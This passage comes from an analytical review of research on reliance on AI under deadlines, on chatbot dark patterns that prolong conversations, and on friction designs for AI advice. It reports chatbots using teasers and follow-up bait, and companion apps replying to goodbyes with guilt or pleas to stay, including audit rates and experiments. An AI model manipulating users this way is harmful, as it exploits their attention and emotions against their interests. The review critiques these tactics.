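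The timing of the advice may help explain why hurried people relied more on the AI in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment but not in Shaw and Nave's. Swaroop and colleagues' participants had the advice on screen when they first read the alien puzzle, while Shaw and Nave's had to open a chat, ask a question and read the reply within 30 seconds. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing an AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. In all three cases, people in a hurry may have kept whatever answer they already had.

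If that is right, deadlines should make AI defaults more powerful, because a hurried person already has an answer when the AI gives one without being asked. But the tasks and time limits also differed, so this is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to compare automatic advice with advice on request, each with and without a deadline.

### Programmers and students

Deadlines also affect longer tasks, where people can rely on AI in ways that counting accepted answers would miss. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance programmers one or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Software recorded their work. A language model then estimated the steps an average programmer would have needed without AI, and the researchers calculated the share of those steps that AI had saved.

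AI saved programmers with one hour an average of 45% of the steps, compared with 31% for those with four hours (p = 0.018). The one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group, and rejected it less often. Simpler measures, including the number of requests and how mentally demanding people said the work was, didn't reliably distinguish the groups. Counting only how often people open a chatbot could therefore miss a change in what they do with the replies.

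Padmakumar and colleagues designed this experiment to validate their measure, and they assumed from earlier research that a shorter deadline would increase reliance. The estimate of how people would have worked without AI comes from a model. Direct reuse of AI output is easier to interpret, although a model labelled those interactions too. Greater reliance wasn't always harmful. Some programmers let AI do a large share of the work and still understood the result well, and several of them said they used it for features they didn't know how to build.

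People who intend to check AI answers may find that they can't. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, interviewed four participants in a 28-hour programming contest. All four said they believed in checking AI output before using it, though no team had a rule about it. One normally asked for code in small pieces that were easy to review, but during the contest "had to let it write a bigger chunk". Another didn't know enough mathematics to judge whether the AI's work was right, a problem that extra time alone would not have solved. These interviews show that such failures happen, but four participants are too few to estimate how often.

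Students also turn to AI when time is short. In *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026), requests to a course chatbot peaked at 92 on the day of an exam, compared with 19 on one of the busier days early that month. The logs record when students asked for help, but not whether they accepted the answers uncritically.

### Who sets the deadline

Users sometimes create part of the time pressure themselves. *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) describes a course in which students had about three weeks for an essay that most said took a couple of days. Around half still named time pressure as an important influence on how they used AI. Many were short of time because they had put the work off or had other things to do, so a longer deadline might not have helped them. Some later regretted it and felt they had missed a chance to learn.

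The housing association, not Dana, set the five o'clock deadline, and it would lose 100 minutes from a wrong report, not 20. At 70% accuracy, her check would save the association an average of 24 minutes, but the deadline makes checking not worthwhile for her. Moving the deadline to 5:03 would solve the problem if she spent the extra time checking.

Employers may shorten deadlines because a draft that once took a morning now takes seconds. The essay experiment gives some idea of what they could lose. People with 10 minutes and continuous access to a chatbot scored 3.49, while people with 30 minutes and no chatbot scored 5.76, so AI did not make up for the lost 20 minutes in that task. An employer could get three of the quicker essays in the same time, which might be worthwhile for routine letters but not for a decision about contaminated water.

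A software engineer quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described this pressure, saying that with AI "you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more". The engineer still had to check the results line by line because they remained responsible for errors. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, surveyed 121 software professionals in 26 countries and found that stress came from managing the work and responsibilities that accompany AI, as well as from learning to use it. The survey asked people to describe experiences in which AI had made their jobs harder, so it can't show how common such experiences are.

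When the sender of a document has no time to check it, the recipient may have to. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient, who had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the task. One objected to colleagues who sent content with a request to verify it, calling this "subcontracting the work to ME". The sender may meet the deadline without saving the organisation any time.

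*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that errors that come back can slow an office even when the typical task gets faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that requests reach Dana at random, one every 20 minutes on average, and that each takes her 10 minutes. By the standard formula for such a queue, a request waits an average of five minutes before she starts it. With AI, nine in ten requests take four minutes, but one in ten comes back with an error and takes 50 minutes in all. Her average falls to 8.6 minutes per request, but the average wait rises to nearly 12 minutes because each long job delays the requests behind it. If a manager set deadlines based on the four-minute jobs, Dana would have no time for the long ones and would have a reason to skip the checks that prevent them.

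Some evidence suggests that employers don't turn all the time saved into more work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a survey published in 2026, asked workers to estimate how AI had changed their working time and their output. If all the time saved had gone into extra production, people who saved more time should have produced more, but the survey found almost no correlation between the two (0.008). Workers may have kept some of the time for themselves or spent it correcting the AI, and errors in their estimates could have hidden a real relationship. Output is also a poor measure of how tight deadlines are. A manager who halves the time allowed for each report, but asks for no more reports, removes the time for checking without increasing output.

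## Features that prolong a conversation

Dana has handed in her report, and the chatbot's offer to make slides for the board is still on her screen. A company can influence whether she replies by making the next message easier to send, or by making the conversation harder or less pleasant to leave.

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots, including several that prolong conversations, in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington. They began with patterns that earlier researchers had identified in websites, games, social media and other technology, and kept those that seemed relevant to chatbots. They worked out what form each might take, looked for examples, and sorted the patterns into five groups, which concern engagement, personal data, misleading information, emotional connection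 and payments.

This method can identify older tricks that would work in a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The examples come from news reports, published research and the researchers' own trial conversations, and a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently next time. The researchers had no examples of some patterns, such as a chatbot demanding payment to keep its memories of a user, or companies targeting users at vulnerable moments. Because they started from older lists, they class follow-up offers as a version of "infinite scrolling", though they acknowledge that a chatbot user has to take a more active part.

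### Follow-up offers

The Tom's Guide article *Chatbait is the new clickbait* gives typical examples of follow-up offers, such as "Want me to create a shorter summary?" The expected reply is "yes", which is much easier than thinking of and writing a request. Refusing takes no clicks, so Dana only has to read the offer and decide whether the board wants slides. However, some people may feel rude leaving a question unanswered.

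A chatbot can prolong a conversation by following one offer with another. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lila Shroff for The Atlantic, in which ChatGPT kept offering headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last. If the last remedy really was the quickest, ChatGPT could have given it first.

OpenAI has since made replying even easier in Codex, its tool for programmers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a trial feature introduced in October predicts the user's next message and may show it in the message box. The user can press Tab to accept the suggestion, then edit it before sending. The predictions are on by default for adults with personal Pro plans, who can turn them off in the settings with one switch. A count of messages would not distinguish programmers who press Tab to save time on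 a request they were about to type from those who accept a task they hadn't thought of.

### When a question is useful

Some questions improve the answer. Before drafting the report, the chatbot could have asked Dana whether her association had changed how it counts complaints. Suppose she would need half a minute to reply, and her reply had a one-in-ten chance of correcting the explanation and saving her 20 minutes of work later. The question would be worth answering, because it would save her a minute and a half on average, after subtracting the time she spent replying. The offer of slides can't improve the report, so it is useful only if somebody wants slides.

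A practical test is therefore whether the user's reply could change the answer to their original request. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on shopping assistants, includes instructions that produce both kinds of question. The model must write three follow-up options for the customer to click. If the request is unclear, the options should offer guesses at what the customer meant. If it is clear but broad, they should narrow it down. If it is already clear and specific, they should broaden it with "complementary, alternative, or exploratory questions". A customer buying a tent may be glad of a reminder about a groundsheet, but the instructions require three options even when the customer needs nothing more.

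Some of Joshi and colleagues' examples are hard to classify. When the researchers asked about furniture for a feng shui design, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, its existing furniture and the budget. The researchers call this "Privacy Zuckering", an established name for getting people to share more than they intended, but accept that such questions can be helpful. These questions pass the test because the size of a room determines which sofa fits.

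In another trial, ChatGPT answered questions about lab results and then offered to interpret the user's own report, suggesting that they leave out their name and ID number. The researchers think this offer takes advantage of a user who is worried and likely to comply. Someone with a puzzling result might find it the most useful part of the reply. Whether such an offer is against the user's interests depends partly on what the company does with the information, which a transcript can't show.

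### Teasers and OpenAI's response

A teaser mentions a detail without giving it. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* collected examples that ChatGPT users shared on Reddit on March 7, 2026. One answer, about a layered haircut called a wolf cut, ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin it, without explaining the mistake.

An ordinary offer, such as one to make slides, describes what the user would get, so they can judge whether they want it. A teaser hides the information they need to make that judgement. For example, a chatbot might tell someone about to have their hair cut that one mistake can ruin it, without naming the mistake. The obvious reply is to ask. A user who doesn't ask risks missing something important, and can't tell how large that risk is without sending another message. Teasers also make the first answer worse, because it should have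 named the mistake.

TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes the same behavior after OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in early March. On March 16, nine days after the Reddit discussion, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". In May it replaced that model with GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI says "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions".

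The timing suggests that complaints mattered, although OpenAI didn't mention them. It gave no figures with either announcement, so outsiders can't tell how much the teasers declined. Their cause is also unclear. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, it said the model reduced "unnecessary dead ends" that could interrupt the flow of conversation. Teasers could have been a side effect if training had rewarded replies that gave the user something to do next. But OpenAI hasn't said this, and "dead ends" may have meant refusals.

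*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides a test that outsiders could use to check such claims. It uses a language model to check whether a chatbot's reply contains any "engagement hooks", such as cliffhangers, unfinished topics that give the user a reason to return, attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away, and invitations like "Come back anytime". The result is only yes or no, so a polite sign-off counts as much as a withheld safety warning. The test's general definition covers any tactic that extends a conversation beyond what the user asked for. That might include Dana's slides, but none of the specific hooks clearly does, so two graders could disagree about the most common kind of follow-up offer.

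There is little public data on how often general assistants end replies with these offers, and there are few experiments that remove them. A company could easily run such an experiment by dropping the offers for a random group of users. If those users sent fewer messages but finished just as much work, the offers were mostly adding conversation.

### The break reminder

ChatGPT may also interrupt a long session with a pop-up that suggests taking a break. Joshi and colleagues criticise the design of its two options. "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while "This was helpful" is small text without a border, and its wording doesn't make clear that it leads out of the conversation.

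Both options take one click, but the exit takes more attention to find and understand. Someone who only wants to clear the pop-up may press the prominent black button without considering a break. But that button is probably the right one for a person in the middle of a task. Joshi and colleagues didn't test how users respond, so the effect of the design is unknown.

They based their criticism on an image OpenAI published. OpenAI's release notes for March, April and October 2026 list no change to the reminder, but the company may have redesigned a button without announcing it.

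### Streaks and unprompted messages

A *streak* rewards people for returning on consecutive days. Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, rewards users for logging in every day for a week. They can spend the rewards on clothes for the chatbot, changes to its personality or appearance, or decorations for its room. Seeing the count reminds people to open the app before the day ends, and they may lose the reward if they don't. If a missed day restarts the count, people lose more progress by missing the sixth day than by missing the first.

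A streak could increase the number of daily users without producing more conversation, because a user may be able to log in and leave without typing anything. Joshi and colleagues accept that game-like rewards aren't always harmful. A streak in a chatbot that teaches Spanish, for example, could help someone keep up a habit they want. The researchers give no data on how streaks affect chatbot users.

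Some chatbots send unprompted messages to people who have left a conversation. Newser reports that AI characters on Instagram sent Shroff direct messages. OpenAI has introduced "dots", agents that continue working on a user's tasks between conversations, and in October 2026 it began letting them text updates to some American subscribers. Each notification prompts the user to open the message and perhaps reply. Users can easily ignore a message, but it has already interrupted them, and to stop all of them they have to mute or disconnect the sender.

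Users have to set up texting before Dots can text them. A text saying that a job is finished could save someone from repeatedly checking on it. The best result might be that the user reads the text and doesn't reply, but a company that measures success by the number of messages would count that as a failure.

### Appeals when the user says goodbye

Some companion apps answer a goodbye with an emotional appeal. Joshi and colleagues reproduce an example from the app Cute AI, in which the chatbot pleads with the user not to "leave cruelly". The appeal invites the user to apologise, explain or stay. The user can still close the app just as easily, but doing so may feel unkind.

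*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often six popular apps replied manipulatively when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply, collecting 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories. Their judgments agreed closely.

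| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The much-quoted figure of 37% is the average share of replies that were manipulative across the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, would lower it to 31%. Neither average gives more weight to apps with more users. The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, appeared in 34% of the manipulative replies. Another 21% of them, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps, implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot. Joshi and colleagues quote the 21% without making clear that it is a share of the manipulative replies.

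De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of real chatbot conversations and found that users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of them, depending on the set. If chatbots had answered 37% of those farewells with an appeal to stay, the appeals would have appeared in only about 4% to 9% of conversations. But farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the heaviest users would probably see more of these appeals.

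Flourish's result suggests that companies can avoid such replies, but the audit can't show why other apps produce them. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, yet Chai had the lowest rate of these replies among the five. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators wanted them to be. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the appeals came from training, developers' instructions or some unplanned effect.

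### What "14 times" means

To test whether these appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply, chosen at random, was either an ordinary farewell or one of five appeals based on the audit. Participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the average results of the two experiments.

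| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
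| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The claim that manipulation increased engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. They sent an average of 3.60, compared with 0.23 after an ordinary farewell. The ratio is large because most people who got the ordinary farewell sent nothing more. The teaser added about three messages and 82 seconds to the conversation. The messages averaged fewer than five words, and "Sure what is it?" was a typical response.

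Unlike the ordinary farewell, which closed the conversation, the appeals gave people something to answer. A harmless question, such as whether they had enjoyed the chat, might also have produced more messages, but no group received one. The experiment therefore shows that these appeals prolonged conversations more than a plain goodbye did, but not how much of the effect came from manipulation. Participants were also in a paid study and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less eager to leave than users who had their own reason to go.

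Much of the extra engagement came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the user replied to an appeal. About 75% of these users repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. Others objected, especially to the reply about grabbing their arm, which drew a negative response from 33% of those who answered it. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" In the researchers' analysis, curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not, which makes the messages a poor measure of satisfaction.

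The "one more thing" reply produced the most messages. People recognised it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, but they were no more likely to want to stop using the app or to criticise it to others. This could make the tactic attractive to companies. However, the raters had read only one exchange, and the complaints about ChatGPT in March 2026 suggest that teasers become more annoying with repetition.

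*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of people whose exchanges with chatbots had become delusional, some of whom sent and received tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages, allowing for how far the conversation had already gone. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. People who were already absorbed may have been more likely to elicit such messages, so the correlation doesn't show that the messages kept them talking.

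These findings may not apply to work assistants. Dana is unlikely to say goodbye to a chatbot that drafted her report, and she would probably find it strange if it begged her to stay. Teasers are more likely to have a similar effect at work, because they depend on curiosity instead of attachment. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes with Jessie as after 15. But those participants had set aside time for a conversation. Dana would have had a good reason to ignore a teaser before five o'clock, unless it hinted at a mistake in her report.

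## Designs that add friction or change the default

The design tools that prolong a conversation can also be used to make people think or to let them leave. Most proposals change what the user contributes, how they get access to the answer, what form the answer takes, or what the default is. Many are *cognitive forcing functions*, which make the user think in a specified way before proceeding. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people pause before they commit to a decision.

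### Forcing functions for AI advice

Much of the research on AI advice builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

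Each participant used two versions of the task, chosen at random. In some versions the advice appeared immediately. In others people had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. The table shows how often the 199 people in the final analysis picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
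|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Advice behind a forcing function | 57% | 27% |

The forcing functions reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. People with no AI still did far better on questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing functions also made people follow fewer correct suggestions, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out.

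A rough calculation from these averages implies that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if the advice appeared immediately and 67% of the time with a forcing function. Forcing functions therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right, so the two effects cancel out if the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing functions would lower average accuracy by nearly four points. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI, but the calculation suggests that adding friction to every answer makes most sense when errors are common, or when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

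*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) objects that these designs still explain only the machine's decision. Dana could wait 30 seconds for the explanation about repairs and still have nothing to compare it with.

### Six chatbots with added friction

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots on GPT-4o that added friction to ordinary chat, guided by 73 designs they had collected from 24 earlier papers. Twenty-four people wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each chatbot, on subjects such as nuclear power and space exploration. They also wrote one paragraph with ordinary ChatGPT and one with no AI.

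The chatbot Think Multiplier requires users to contribute more. If Dana typed "Why did complaints rise?", it would reject the message for having fewer than 20 words. She might add that the figures cover last year, that March was the worst month and that she suspects slow repairs. The chatbot would then reply at about half the length of her message, so she would have to write more to get a longer answer.

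With Timer Lockout, Dana asks her question as usual and the chatbot writes a full answer, but a panel covers it. She slides a control to uncover the text and has 15 seconds to read it before the panel returns. She can uncover the answer again, but she can't copy any of it into her report.

Elenchus replies only with questions. If Dana asks why complaints rose, it might respond with a question about whether she has considered a change in how the association counts them. She then has to check for one and write the paragraph herself.

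The other three are variations on these ideas. User Echo asks people to write a tentative answer before it gives its own. Hold Reveal blurs the reply unless the user holds down four keys near the corners of the keyboard. Less is More shows the reply one sentence at a time.

| | Feeling of ownership (1 to 5) | Recalled their text better than with ChatGPT | Recognised their own sentence better than with ChatGPT |
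|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.0 | – | – |
| Hold Reveal | 3.0 | Yes | No clear difference |
| User Echo | 3.0 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Timer Lockout | 3.2 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Less is More | 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Think Multiplier | 3.9 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Elenchus | 4.3 | Yes | Yes |
| No AI | 4.7 | Yes | No clear difference |

All six chatbots increased workload and took longer than ChatGPT. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with ChatGPT. Think Multiplier added 3.41 minutes and Elenchus added 2.96. People recalled more of what they had written with Elenchus, scoring 0.78 out of 1 compared with 0.38 for ChatGPT.

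Writing without AI took less time than any of the six friction designs, and it gave people the strongest feeling of ownership and the highest recall score, 0.88. For a short opinion paragraph that needs no research, people apparently stayed involved most easily by not using the chatbot. Friction might still be worthwhile if it helped people write something better than they could alone, but Chen and Gero didn't score the quality of the paragraphs. A fairer test would be a longer task in which the chatbot can supply information the user doesn't have.

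### Why the effort sometimes went into the interface

Someone using Timer Lockout has to memorize the text before it disappears or keep uncovering it, and neither helps them decide whether the text is right. One participant reported being preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". Another couldn't scroll through the reply because Hold Reveal occupied both hands. People responded by asking for shorter answers they could take in before losing them, and some stopped relying on the chatbot and wrote the paragraph themselves. That is a success if the aim is to discourage unnecessary use of AI, but it doesn't help people understand the answers they do need.

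Think Multiplier directed more of users' effort to the subject, but measured that effort by word count. One participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Chen and Gero had expected padding and made the chatbot reject some kinds of repetition, but one person still got past the limit with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new messages.

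*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from educational psychology for this difference. Effort spent on a cluttered or slow interface is "extraneous", and effort spent understanding the problem is "germane". The same design can demand either kind, depending on the user. One of Chen and Gero's participants found the questions from Elenchus "pretty helpful" for deciding what to think about. Another had already settled on an argument and wanted evidence for it, so the questions only delayed the work.

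User Echo got people to state their own ideas first, but they didn't remember the finished paragraph significantly better than with ChatGPT. Chen and Gero suggest this is because the chatbot could still give people complete prose to adopt once they had contributed an idea. Think Multiplier prevented this by always keeping its reply shorter than the user's message. The two designs also differed in other ways, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

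### Questions about the AI's plan

Some AI tools show the user a plan before producing a long document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help people notice mistakes. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft.

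Participants first judged whether the work was ready to use. One group then chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it, by picking from a list or writing an answer. Another group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only pressed "Proceed". Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback on it.

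In Dana's case, the plan might include a step comparing last year's complaints with the previous year's. Asking what the step assumes could lead her to notice that the comparison is valid only if the association counted complaints the same way in both years. Asking what would happen if the step failed might only make her imagine a report without the comparison.

The group that considered assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the group that considered hypothetical changes accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the control group. The results therefore show that the choice of question matters, but not that asking either question is better than asking none.

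A second analysis, which allowed for differences between tasks and participants, seems to contradict the first. In it, the odds of an accurate judgement in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). However, it ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the raw results, and it also reverses the finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. Both reversals would occur if the second analysis had counted inaccurate judgements as accurate ones, but someone would have to check the data to find out whether it did. If so, the analysis would be good evidence that asking about assumptions leads to more accurate judgements than asking nothing.

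People's opinions were a poor guide to what worked. Those who answered both kinds of question rated the exercise significantly more helpful than those who answered either kind alone, yet they didn't catch significantly more errors than the control group. Two rounds of questions may feel more useful because they involve more thinking, even if that thinking doesn't help people find the mistake. A company that chose between these designs by user rating would have picked the longest one. According to the paper's summary, people found the hypothetical question more helpful than the one about assumptions, but the difference in ratings wasn't significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the question about assumptions and four the hypothetical one.

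### Showing evidence and giving warnings

Another approach leaves the answer in place and shows how well the sources support it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that divides a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from research papers. If the answer leaves out relevant claims from those papers, the interface lists them in red.

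The study's 26 participants, researchers and engineers at NASA, used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface with links to source passages for another. In each task they edited an AI draft of about 300 words on plans for missions to Mars. PaperTrail reduced their trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they changed the drafts no more than they did with the simpler interface. The edited texts' similarity to the original, where 1 means no changes, was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface. Participants also found PaperTrail significantly harder to use.

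More than half the participants mentioned a lack of time. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes for each task, and the system responded slowly. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The checking rule described earlier can explain this. PaperTrail lowered people's estimate of how often the AI was right, which should have made checking more attractive, but they still had to read its many panels and correct the text themselves. However, the researchers measured how much people edited, not whether they removed errors, so someone who checked a sentence and left it alone because it was accurate would have counted as relying on the AI.

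Warnings require less of the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, an animated dog that watches a conversation and alerts the user when the chatbot flatters them, favours a brand or tries to steer them in some other way. They tested it with 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation using a chatbot the researchers had set up to manipulate them.

People who received no warning followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations. Those who received a simple warning at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, people followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment can't show whether the written response weakened the warning or made no difference, but it gives companies little reason to require one.

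The warnings also changed what people did without making them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

### Several answers instead of one

A chatbot could give Dana three possible explanations side by side: repairs, the way the association counts complaints, and a rise in the number of tenants. She couldn't paste all three into her report as the cause, so she would have to compare them.

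In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several "personas" at once, each with its own opinions or area of expertise. They draw on role-playing games, in which players with different roles have to combine their abilities. The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. They acknowledge that developers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated scores or expert ratings, which don't show what ordinary users do with several answers.

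The same model usually writes all the personas, so their disagreement may be shallower than it looks. If Dana never gave the chatbot the note about how her association counts complaints, every persona would lack it. If all three then discussed repairs, she could become more confident in the wrong explanation. Xu and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend using AI systems that differ substantially from one another, with one acting as a devil's advocate. That would help with open questions. When a question has one well-established answer, an AI told to disagree has to produce a weak objection, and the user has to spend time rejecting it.

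### Trying first

An ordinary chatbot gives its answer first, and the user's own attempt is optional. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, reversed that order for some of their 130 participants, who solved two well-known puzzles, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem (whether a game show contestant should switch doors).

People who worked on puzzles without AI got 33% of the answers right. Those who could consult ChatGPT immediately, by clicking on prepared questions, got 49%. A third group tried each puzzle without ChatGPT and then again with it, getting 38% right on the first attempt and 67% on the second.

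Trying first made people more interested in help. They opened an average of 1.33 prepared questions, compared with 0.63 for people who had ChatGPT from the start. Because ChatGPT's replies were always correct, people who consulted it more were bound to benefit. The experiment therefore shows that trying first can reduce underreliance, but not that it protects people from wrong answers. If the replies had been wrong, the same curiosity might have led people to accept more errors. Some of the third group's improvement may also have come from having two chances at each puzzle. The experiment can't show how much, because it had no group that answered twice without AI.

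Participants could skip the first attempt, but they skipped only one. By contrast, the design newsletter Sendfull, in *ep. 89. Cognitive Offloading to AI* (2026), argues that pauses for thought have to be compulsory. It cites a paper in which adding reflection prompts to AI help made no difference because the AI was so convenient. The two results may be compatible, because the attempt in *Thinking Twice* was the default and people had to act to avoid it, whereas they can ignore a prompt beside a finished answer. Participants may also have skipped so little because two puzzles in a paid study are much less tiring than a page of homework.

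Attempting the task first takes time, but it makes the AI's answer quicker to check. Once Dana has worked through the complaint figures, she can compare her explanation with the chatbot's in seconds. If she starts with the chatbot's draft, checking it properly means doing the work she hoped to avoid. This arrangement suits people who have time to spare, as Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment also suggested, but it is less suitable just before a deadline.

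### Hints instead of solutions

Sendfull summarises the best-known test of a chatbot with guardrails, an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high school students. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat window. Another used a version that gave hints, followed teacher-designed prompts and was instructed not to reveal solutions. A third group had no AI.

Both groups with AI did better during practice than the group without it. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the guarded tutor did not have this disadvantage.

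The comparison is useful because both groups had a capable chatbot, so the difference came from how it helped them. But the guarded version changed several things at once, so the hints may not explain all of the difference. In this study, the guarded tutor let students practise more successfully without harming their later work alone, but they then did no better than students who had practised without AI.

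A separate experiment that Sendfull describes shows that users can come to depend even on prompts to think. It followed 1,625 students on ten courses who reviewed each other's work while an AI flagged weak comments and encouraged them to revise. When the AI prompts stopped after four weeks, students immediately returned to writing shorter, more generic comments. Others who received a checklist in place of the prompts did better than students with no support, but not as well as those who kept the AI. A design can therefore improve users' work without teaching them to do the same alone. That may be acceptable at the housing association, where Dana will still have the tool next year, but it is a more serious problem in a course that ends with an exam.

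Companies have begun to offer similar designs. In July 2025 OpenAI introduced Study Mode, which it described as helping people work through problems step by step "instead of just getting an answer". Users choose whether to turn it on. Chen and Gero take its existence as a sign of interest in friction that people can control, though the launch shows only that OpenAI was willing to offer it, not how many people use it.

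The optional design also makes the school experiment weaker evidence about Study Mode. Students in that experiment couldn't turn off the hints, whereas Study Mode users can switch to the ordinary chatbot when they get stuck. Students who leave the mode on are also probably more motivated than those who don't, so comparing the two groups' grades would overstate its effect. A better test would turn it on by default for randomly chosen students and record how many turned it off, and when.

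### Help on request and an easy exit

A company can also change a default without making anyone work harder. The panel in Dana's word processor could stay closed until she clicked a button. People who don't want AI would no longer have to search for an opt-out, and opening the panel would take little effort for people who do.

Requiring people to press a button to get AI advice may not reduce use much. In the experiments on film details by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who had to request advice did so for nearly every question when no money was at stake. A button mainly protects people who would rather not ask, or who would ask only when stuck, and it doesn't help anyone judge the answer they get.

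A chatbot that is easy to leave would be just as simple to build. It could finish Dana's report without offering slides and keep such suggestions in a menu for people who wanted them. A companion app could reply to a goodbye with an ordinary farewell. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, most people who got one left when they said they would. These changes would remove features designed to keep people talking, without requiring extra thought from the user.

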